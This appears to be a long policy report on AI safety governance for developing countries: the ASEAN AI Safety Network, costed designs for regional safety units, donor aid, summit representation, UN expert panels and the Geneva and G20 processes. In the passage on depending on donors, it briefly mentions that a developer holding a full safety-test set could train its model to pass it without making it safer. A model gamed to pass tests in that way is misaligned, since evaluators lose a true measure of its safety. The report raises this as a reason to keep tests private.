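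ASEAN leaders announced the ASEAN AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI Safe, in a declaration that ASEAN (2025) dates to 26 October 2025. Malaysia had led the preparations, including a feasibility study. The network is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research and help governments develop safeguards, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The leaders recognised risks such as fraud and misinformation and named civil society groups as partners.

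Participation is voluntary, and the network cannot bind anyone. It supports two existing groups, the meeting of senior digital officials and the Singapore-led working group on AI governance.

The launch of the ASEAN AI Safety Network has been delayed. In December 2025, Malaysia was expected to host its headquarters from early 2026, with a permanent staff and a council of senior officials to direct it (US-ASEAN Business Council, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026*, 2025). The digital ministers endorsed the declaration in January, and Gobind confirmed that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (The Star, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026). But on 18 July, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, was still promising a formal launch "within this year" (*Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, 2026). There was no public sign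 of a launch by early December, so the network probably exists only in documents and planning meetings.

Money may be part of the reason. The leaders left ministers to find a "sustainable funding model", and Gobind's January statement gives no budget. In ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), the ministers encouraged outside governments and international organisations to help with financing and training for digital work generally, which suggests that some of the network's money may come from abroad.

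The same ministers hoped that cooperation on AI would strengthen ASEAN's "collective voice in global AI governance". The network could help with this even before its members agree on anything. For example, within three days of a summit host sending out a draft, three specialists in Kuala Lumpur could send all eleven governments a four-page note on what each paragraph would require, with suggested changes. Laos would get an analysis that it couldn't have produced alone, and members that didn't need the note, such as Singapore, could ignore it.

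A joint position would be harder, since ASEAN decides by consensus and its members want different things from AI. Indonesia has urged ASEAN to develop a governance framework and warned that unequal access to AI could widen gaps within the region, according to Awani's *Indonesia gesa ASEAN bangunkan rangka kerja tadbir urus AI bersama* (2026). Vietnam focuses more on data protection and cybersecurity, and Myanmar's government can do little while the civil war continues.

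### Kenya, India and the Global South network

Technical skill and access to other countries' technical work do not always go together. Kenya had no AI safety institute at the time of the Seoul summit in May 2024, but it became a founding member of the international network of institutes that November. According to Digital Watch, Kenya's special envoy, Philip Thigo, said in February 2026 that Kenya was still the network's only member from the Global South. He evidently did not count Singapore, which is also a member.

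India's government announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, with the work spread among universities and other research bodies. India has far more AI researchers than Kenya, but Thigo's remark implies that it was outside the international network a year later. It can run many tests of its own, but it lacks Kenya's opportunity to see how other members design their tests and to comment while the methods are still changing. It also has to find other ways to share its results with members.

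Kenya's case is encouraging for Southeast Asia because it suggests that a government can join before it has a large institute. Malaysia may be able to do the same once its institute has staff. But membership would not supply those staff, and a member with nobody free to run a joint test would gain little beyond the papers.

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, launched at the New Delhi summit, is a group of research and civil society organisations supported by the Indian government. Its five founders, none of them from Southeast Asia, are Digital Futures Lab, the Centre for Responsible AI in Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab argued at the launch that many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that independent groups could find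 risks that laboratory tests miss.

The network planned five projects for its first year:

- tests of how models perform in many languages
- a classification of harms related to gender, for use in incident reports
- guidelines for governments that buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, starting with effects on jobs
- studies of whether AI tools help doctors and other health workers

Most of these would help with the evidence step in Selat's case. The guidelines for buyers could be useful even without a summit. A health ministry buying an AI system for 300 clinics can make testing in the local language a condition of the contract, and the seller has a good reason to agree.

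The weakness is that researchers can't commit a government or settle an argument between its ministries. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, also worried that too many safety networks were starting at once, including others in Africa, China and the UN system, and asked for coordination. If a ministry has two AI officials, they could easily spend the whole year attending these networks' meetings.

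### What a safety unit would cost

The British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI safety institute in 2023. In 2022, Singapore announced S$50 million for the centre that later became its AI safety institute. If the British money was for two years and Singapore's for five, they come to about £50 million and S$10 million a year. Canada's C$50 million over five years comes to a yearly amount close to Singapore's. These comparisons are rough because they use announced sums, not audited spending.

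The other two rows of the table are invented budgets. The conversions use $1.30 to the pound and 1.30 Singapore dollars to the US dollar.

| Unit | Staff | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | Varies | About $65 million |
| Singapore's institute | Varies | About $8 million |
| Small national unit | 8 | $1 million |
| Unit shared by eleven ASEAN members | 40 | $7 million, or about $640,000 per member |

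The national unit would pay eight people $50,000 each, including taxes and benefits. It would also spend $250,000 on computing and access to models, $140,000 on local testers, $60,000 on travel and $150,000 on a secure office and administration.

The shared unit would pay 40 specialists $80,000 each, or $3.2 million in total, because it would need higher wages to attract people from across the region. Computing would cost $1.5 million, testers in eleven countries $1.1 million, travel $400,000, and offices and administration $800,000.

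Eleven separate national units would cost $11 million a year. The shared unit would cost $7 million and could afford specialists, such as a biologist or a scam-centre researcher, whom a national team of eight probably couldn't. Each government would still need two officials at home to read the unit's work, get agreement between ministries, and negotiate, which might cost $160,000 a year with travel. Each country would then pay about $800,000 a year, a fifth less than for a national unit, and have access to a much larger staff.

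Wages are the least certain item. If the shared unit had to pay $160,000 a person to stop its specialists from leaving for AI companies, its budget would rise to about $10 million.

Dividing the cost could be difficult. ASEAN's members pay equal shares of its secretariat's budget, but an equal share here would be $640,000, which is a serious sum for Timor-Leste, though trivial for Singapore. The six countries with more developed AI policies could pay $1 million each and the other five $200,000 each, which also comes to $7 million. Brunei is rich and could reasonably pay more. But $1 million would also buy Malaysia or Vietnam a small unit of its own, under its own minister, so the countries best able to pay for a shared unit need it least. Malaysia is already working on a national institute.

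Both units could test models in local languages, collect evidence on fraud and read the British institute's results critically, which would meet most of Selat's needs. Neither could copy the institute, whose staff test powerful models before companies release them and study dangers such as biological weapons.

### Which aid would help a delegation?

Donors and researchers have proposed several kinds of help for countries with little AI capacity. The best way to compare them is by what each would enable officials to do that they couldn't before.

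| Aid | What a delegation could then do | What it might still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Computing credits | Run open-weight models and larger tests | People to design the tests and judge the answers |
| Researcher exchanges | Question another government's methods and know whom to call there | The researcher, if they stay abroad |
| Short training courses | Read a draft and ask better questions | Evidence, and time to use the training |
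| Shared tests | Bring its own findings and join the technical follow-up | Authority to act on the results |

Computing credits, which are vouchers for a company's cloud services, are easy to give and probably overrated. In a simple language test, most of the money goes to people. Suppose a team puts 5,000 questions in Khmer to five models and gets 25,000 answers. At 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) per answer and $20 per million tokens, the models would cost about $500. Native speakers spending three minutes judging each answer would need 1,250 hours, which would cost $12,500 at $10 an hour. Credits help much more with adapting open models or running long tests of AI agents.

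Shared tests are the most useful of the four for a summit. The work Singapore's institute did with Japan is a good model. The partners agreed on a method, and each checked the answers in languages its people know well. Cambodia could join such a project with three linguists and one engineer. By the end it would have four people who understood the test and results that other governments had helped to produce, and it could use both in a negotiation.

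Exchanges are slower but can do something similar for a country that starts with no specialists. Six months in another country's institute would teach an official how testers make decisions when the evidence is unclear, which a short course can't really do. The home ministry would have to keep the official's job open and pay enough to bring them back. A week's course is still worthwhile for lawyers and diplomats, who need to understand the specialists without becoming specialists.

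Paying part of a few civil servants' salaries for several years may be the most useful aid, but it may also be the least attractive to donors because it brings them little publicity. Without a civil servant to read drafts, the credits and courses have little effect on a delegation's work.

### Depending on donors

Outside help can leave a country's safety work dependent on decisions made elsewhere. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias. A ministry that relied on British tests for evidence of bias would have had to find another partner. Even a very large donor can leave quickly. The United States closed its main aid agency, USAID, later that year.

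A donor can also influence a government's position without asking for anything. If one company provides all of a ministry's computing credits, officials may hesitate to publish test results that show that company's model doing badly. They can reduce the problem by agreeing on the right to publish before the work begins. They should also keep some test questions private, because a developer that has the full set can train its model to pass them without making it any safer on similar requests.

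A government has more freedom when it has several donors, and ASEAN is well placed to work with more than one. Its cybersecurity training already involves Japan and Singapore. The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026) reports that Malaysia called in November 2026 for closer cooperation with China on AI rules and safeguards. Kao had proposed something similar in Shanghai in July, including cooperation on standards and training. Chinese help would reduce dependence on Western governments and companies, but it could bring its own pressures, especially if the training taught officials to apply only one country's standards.

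Most ASEAN governments could afford to fund the two officials in the shared-unit example themselves, at about $160,000 a year including travel. The people who decide what to ask for at a summit would then not owe their jobs to another delegation. Donors could fund the tests, computers and exchanges with less risk, because the country would still have officials who knew what to do next if a donor withdrew and a project ended.

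## What kind of representation would give developing countries influence?

Developing countries would gain the most influence from a place in the group that drafts the text, if they saw drafts early enough to respond. No existing arrangement offers both. The UN's dialogue is open to every government but had no text to negotiate, and the small groups that write texts include few poorer countries.

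| Design | Who gets in | Who drafts | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN dialogue | Every member state | Two co-chairs, who write a summary | Nobody, as there is no joint decision | Slow to set up, then one meeting a year |
| ASEAN seat | One speaker for eleven countries | Members' officials | All eleven, by consensus | Weeks or months for each position |
| Rotating hosts and co-chairs | Governments the host invites | The host, with help from working groups | Each government, by signing or not | About a year for each summit |
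| Two-track summit, core group | About fifteen countries and the EU, with AI companies as observers | The core group and the host | The core group sets the agenda; the host has the last word on results | Yearly, with meetings in between |
| Two-track summit, wider group | Countries that the host or core group chooses | The host | The host | Yearly |

### A forum for every government

UN members agreed in September 2024 to create a dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel. They adopted the rules for both on 26 August 2025, after months of negotiation in New York, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The first dialogue took place in July 2026, 22 months after members agreed to create it, while the Seoul summit took place less than seven months after the Bletchley summit.

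Unlike the summits, the UN General Assembly can act by majority vote, which gives small states an advantage. According to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, the United States objected to the scientific panel, complaining of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen its members. The Assembly appointed the panel anyway. At a meeting that works by consensus, the same objection could have blocked the appointment.

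A majority can't make a powerful country comply, though. An Assembly resolution on testing frontier models would achieve little if the American government told its companies to ignore it. The UN-centred global system that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want would face the same difficulty, and so would the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that China has proposed.

The UN forum is probably most useful for deciding which harms deserve attention. The co-chairs of the 2027 dialogue in New York would find it hard to refuse if 120 governments asked for a session on AI-assisted fraud.

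### One seat for a region

The European Union and the African Union are both members of the G20, the group of large economies. ASEAN could seek a similar seat at the AI summits, with one delegation speaking for all its members. Laos and Timor-Leste, which have attended few or none of the summits, would then be represented without paying for their own delegations. The ASEAN speaker would also be harder to ignore than a deputy minister from one small country, because he or she would represent almost 700 million people.

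ASEAN's charter requires decisions by consultation and consensus, so any one member can hold up a common position. If each of the eleven governments had a 90 percent chance of clearing a text within two weeks, and their decisions were independent, the chance of all eleven doing so would be about 31 percent (0.9^11). Raising each government's chance to 95 percent would increase that to only about 57 percent.

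Consensus can also weaken what the members agree on. If the Philippines proposed asking AI companies to test whether their models help "scam centres in Southeast Asia", Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, where the centres operate, might object because the phrase embarrasses them. The members could settle on "online fraud in all regions", which would give a tester in London no reason to study how the scam centres work. On a more sensitive subject they might produce nothing. In July 2012 ASEAN's foreign ministers ended their annual meeting without a joint statement for the first time in 45 years, because they couldn't agree on how to mention disputes in the South China Sea.

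A speaker presenting a joint position also has little room to bargain. If the host offers a compromise late in the talks, the speaker has to consult eleven governments or stay silent. The EU manages this better because it has standing arrangements for consulting its members, who approved the Paris summit's statement in under two days.

ASEAN could copy some of that. Under a silence procedure, a text becomes the common position unless a member objects by a deadline, so a ministry can't block it just by being slow. The members could also let a smaller group speak for itself. A statement from six willing governments would have less weight than one from ASEAN, but it could name the scam centres. A regional seat would still work best alongside national seats. If it replaced them, Indonesia and the Philippines would lose places they already have.

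### Hosts and co-chairs

The host has more influence over a summit than any guest. But the text from the New Delhi summit contains little on safety, which suggests that a host from a developing country may not use that influence to raise the harms developing countries face.

Hosting is also expensive. Switzerland expects the main event of its 2027 summit to cost about 6 million Swiss francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). A forty-person safety unit for all of ASEAN might cost roughly the same for a year. The United Arab Emirates, another rich country, will host in 2028, so a developing country's next chance to host is 2029.

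*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) discusses several ways to share hosting. Two countries, perhaps a richer and a poorer one, could host together, which would split the cost but might end in deadlock if they disagreed. Three successive hosts could also agree on a common agenda, as holders of the EU Council presidency do. If the summits adopted this now, the three would be India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, and India would keep some say over the Geneva programme.

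Co-chairing a drafting group is cheaper than hosting a summit and may give a country more influence over a particular sentence in the declaration. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) already requires the UN's scientific panel to elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. A summit host could apply the same rule to the drafting group. A co-chair from Kenya, for example, would then see every proposed change and could ask why a paragraph on fraud had been deleted.

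### The two-track proposal

Velasco and colleagues recommend a core group for the governance of advanced AI, with the leading AI companies as members or observers, and a wider group for its public benefits and effects on society. Governments would focus their political declarations on the core group's subjects.

They suggest four criteria for membership of the core group:

- national AI capabilities
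- legal authority over organisations that develop the most advanced AI
- a concentration of expert talent
- a regulatory framework, whether established or still in development

They would review the criteria periodically. Based on these criteria, they list fifteen possible members besides the EU: Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. These are the ten countries from the leaders' session at Seoul plus five others. China and India are the only developing countries on the list, and no country is from Africa or Latin America.

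#### Would it include anyone from Southeast Asia besides Singapore?

Velasco and colleagues join their criteria with "and/or", so it is unclear how many a country must meet. The table compares the region's governments against these criteria as of late 2026.

| Country | Capabilities, developers and talent | Regulation | Case for membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Strong expertise and a working safety institute, but no company among the sixteen at Seoul | Rules on generative AI | Already on the list |
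| Vietnam | No frontier developer, early safety research | General AI law in force since March 2026 | Good on regulation alone |
| Malaysia | Large data centres, no frontier developer | AI bill due in parliament by early 2027 | Good on regulation alone |
| Indonesia, Philippines, Thailand | No frontier developer, some research | National strategies and mostly voluntary rules | Weak |
| Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, Timor-Leste | Very few specialists | No national AI strategy | None |

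If a country had to have a frontier developer, no Southeast Asian state would qualify, and Singapore would lose its place along with Spain and several others. If a regulatory framework were enough, Vietnam would qualify and Malaysia probably would too, since the criterion includes frameworks still in development. Velasco and colleagues wrote before Vietnam had passed its law, so their list does not take it into account. Still, most likely only Singapore would join at first, because the existing members would probably apply the criteria and would have little reason to interpret them generously.

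None of the criteria covers where companies train their models. Malaysia has authority over large data centres but not over the companies that develop models in them. A fifth criterion, for countries that host a large share of the world's AI computing power, would fill this gap and be easy to defend on safety grounds.

#### What the wider group could influence

The core group's members would choose the hosts and would be the only countries allowed to bid. They would also form the committee that could propose countries for the wider group. Velasco and colleagues want hosting to rotate between regions "when feasible", but under their list no country in Africa or Latin America could bid, and Singapore would be the only country in Southeast Asia that could.

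Dividing subjects between the two groups would also cause problems. An AI agent that runs an entire fraud, for example, is an advanced system that causes an everyday harm across borders. The core group could take it up, but its members might prefer to focus on biological weapons, and the wider group would mainly discuss opportunities. The Philippines could end up raising fraud in a group that had been asked to discuss public benefits.

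Velasco and colleagues could reasonably argue that a small group can agree faster, and that countries with fewer resources already take part in other institutions that deal with AI more broadly. They also want the summits to address the needs of the Global South. Not all of the memo's many co-authors endorse every recommendation.

The proposal would be much better with a few elected seats. Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America could each choose one extra member for two years, much as regions fill the temporary seats on the UN Security Council. This would slow the group only slightly. In a ninety-minute session, nineteen delegations, counting the EU, would have just under five minutes each, compared with about five and a half for the original sixteen. Each elected member should be required to consult its neighbours and send them the drafts, or the seat would mostly benefit the country that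 held it.

### Two expert panels

Experts can influence what governments believe about AI's dangers without negotiating anything. The two panels that matter most are the one advising the International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

| | Safety report's advisory panel | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Each of the thirty countries invited to Bletchley can nominate one expert | An open call, then a recommendation by the Secretary-General and a vote by the General Assembly |
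| Southeast Asia | Places for Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore | At least two members |
| Africa | Places for Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda | At least four members |
| Main task | Comment on drafts | Write a yearly report |

At the time of the Seoul summit, eleven of the thirty countries with a place on the safety report's panel were developing countries. Nine of the thirty were in Europe, and India was the only one in South Asia. Countries without a place, such as Vietnam, could not nominate a scientist, however well qualified.

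The UN panel was more open. More than 2,600 people were candidates for its 40 places, and its members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. A June 2025 draft of the panel's rules (United Nations, 2025) let governments nominate people but allowed no more than two members of the same nationality and barred UN employees.

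IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* lists experts from countries including Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda, Mexico, Pakistan and Singapore. Germany and the United States have two each. Inquirer names Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, as a member of the panel.

A panel member can point out that a chapter on fraud ignores scam centres, supply the missing studies and explain the finished report to ministers at home. But she can't commit her government to anything or let her minister tell her what to write. The safety report's advisers have even less power, because the writers decide whether to accept their comments.

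The UN panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. A July draft (United Nations, 2025) described the panel's task as analysing existing research. That puts poorly studied countries at a disadvantage. If nobody has tested whether models refuse to write scam messages in Khmer, the panel has no results to summarise, even if many of its members are Southeast Asian. A small grant for a university in Phnom Penh to run such tests might improve the next report more than adding another member would.

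Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger* warns that the new bodies could fail for lack of accountability and enforcement, as earlier international efforts have. This criticism is fair of the dialogue but less so of the panel, because scientific reports usually have an effect when others use them, such as a negotiator who needs proof that a harm is real.

### Drafts, fares and passes

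A government with a seat at a summit may still be unable to participate effectively. The most detailed proposals on this come from a consultation for the Geneva summit, summarised in GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026). The consultation drew on a roundtable of 42 people and 52 substantive written submissions. Contributors asked for fast-track visas, payments to participants from lower-income countries, and multilingual meetings that people could join online. They also wanted the organisers to explain how they set the agenda, choose participants and use the advice they receive.

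The consultation itself had a representation problem. Most of the roundtable's participants came from Swiss companies, universities and public bodies. Contributors called for the Global South to help create the summit, not just attend it, but they most often suggested partnering with the governments of rich countries such as Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

Seeing drafts early would probably help most, and it would cost almost nothing. A host could send the first draft to every invited government eight weeks before the summit and publish it, along with each proposed change and the government that proposed it. Publication would make some diplomats more cautious, but it would also let voters in Kenya or Indonesia see whether their government had asked for any changes.

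Travel costs little compared with the rest of a summit. If a host paid $3,000 per person to bring two officials from each of seventy poorer countries, it would spend $420,000, well under a tenth of the expected cost of the Geneva event. The money should cover officials who know the subject, since a ministry with one funded ticket will tend to give it to the minister.

Interpretation would help some regions more than others. The UN's six official languages include French and Spanish, which many African and Latin American delegates speak, but no language native to Southeast Asia. ASEAN works in English, so its diplomats can usually follow a negotiation. The police officer or labour inspector who knows most about a harm may not be able to, and would need a translated draft to read in their own country more than an interpreter in Geneva.

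Access rules also tend to favour governments over civil society. For its 2026 AI for Good summit, a separate event in Geneva, the UN's digital agency, the ITU, offered member states unlimited free "Gold" passes for their delegations. Each nongovernmental organisation accredited to the UN in Geneva could have two, according to the ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026). Two passes are enough for most groups, but the bigger obstacle for a small one, such as an association of fraud victims in Manila, is getting accredited.

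### Are the real decisions made elsewhere?

On 28 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, spoke by telephone to Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. He asked what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were and what governments should do, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He also planned to call OpenAI's Sam Altman. Two days later he announced a plan for international rules. A sceptic could say that the important discussion took place on these calls, outside any summit and without developing countries.

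American policy gives the sceptic a stronger case. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe describes "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States after the Trump administration cut off access to Fable, an Anthropic model. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), from the Swiss research centre C4DT, likewise treats American export controls on frontier models as a shock that showed other countries how dependent they had become. Even close American allies had to accept the result, and giving a country such as Thailand a prominent place at a summit would not have changed it.

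The objection is largely right about who decides when to release or withdraw a frontier model. Summits have more influence over what companies promise to do around those decisions. At Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and Velasco and colleagues argue that the early summits also strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies. Many of those co-authors work on AI governance and had reason to value the summits, but anyone can read the published frameworks.

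Developing countries could therefore use a seat to ask companies to take on specific duties, such as warning every affected government within 24 hours of a serious incident, or giving thirty days' notice before withdrawing a model for commercial reasons. A hospital in Cebu that uses the model to triage patients could test a replacement in that time. The US government would be unlikely to accept a notice period for its own security decisions, so the notice requirement would not cover a case like Fable.

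A government that buys AI systems can write notice periods into its contracts without a summit, and several ASEAN governments buying together could probably get better terms than one. Summits are more useful for countries with little buying power, since a company that makes a public promise to all governments can't easily exclude the small ones.

### What Geneva offers in 2027

Switzerland has two priorities for the Geneva summit: AI as a source of prosperity for everyone, and the trustworthy, safe use of AI. Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, said in July 2026 that Switzerland wanted to press, among other issues, the participation of all countries in AI, including developing ones (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026). He also named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats. These threats are closer to the African Union's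 list of risks than anything in the New Delhi declaration is.

The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations. It wants partnerships and initiatives that outlast the meeting, and has promised that sponsors will not influence the agenda or political results. Its August announcement contains no rule on who will draft a joint text or when governments will see it.

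For now, the best opportunity for outsiders is "Road to Geneva", a series of events and consultations before the summit. Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications describes them as open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, and event organisers can announce them on the summit's website. C4DT held one near Lausanne in November 2026 on how countries can cope with dependence on American and Chinese AI. For people in Vientiane, attending an event in Switzerland is as hard as attending the summit. But a university in Jakarta or Nairobi could propose its own event, invite police and health workers who are unlikely to travel to Geneva, and send the summit's organisers a page of suggested wording.

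### What the Manchester Compact offers

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants the members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Burnham has proposed four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
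- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The guardrail on reporting could be the most valuable to developing countries, depending on which governments developers would have to tell. Malaysia and Kenya would gain information they can't get by themselves if the final text means all affected governments, but little would change if it means only the governments of countries where the companies have their headquarters. The guardrails don't mention job losses or weak safeguards in local languages, although the one on bad actors could cover fraud.

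Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. That expertise could help Malaysia's planned institute before anyone signs a compact. Britain has already backed an African AI safety hub, which is meant to train researchers, develop tools for African conditions and give Africans a bigger part in making global rules, according to the UK government.

Agreement will be difficult. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Britain presents itself as an honest broker. But Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reports that the United States planned to urge G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), from the American G20 presidency, opens with productivity, industry and growth. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account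 of Politico's reporting, also lists China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as obstacles.

The G20's membership is narrower than the UN's but includes more of the developing world than the leaders' session at Seoul did. Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa are members, and the African Union represents its continent. A host can still try to exclude a member, as when Donald Trump said in November 2025 that South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 G20 summit in Miami.

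Indonesia is the G20's only member from Southeast Asia. G20 hosts have usually invited ASEAN's chair as a guest, and Singapore will be chair in 2027. Britain's institute plans to publish proposed standards before the Miami meeting in December 2026, so Vietnam, Malaysia and the Philippines may have only a few months to get their comments into the negotiations through Indonesia or Singapore.
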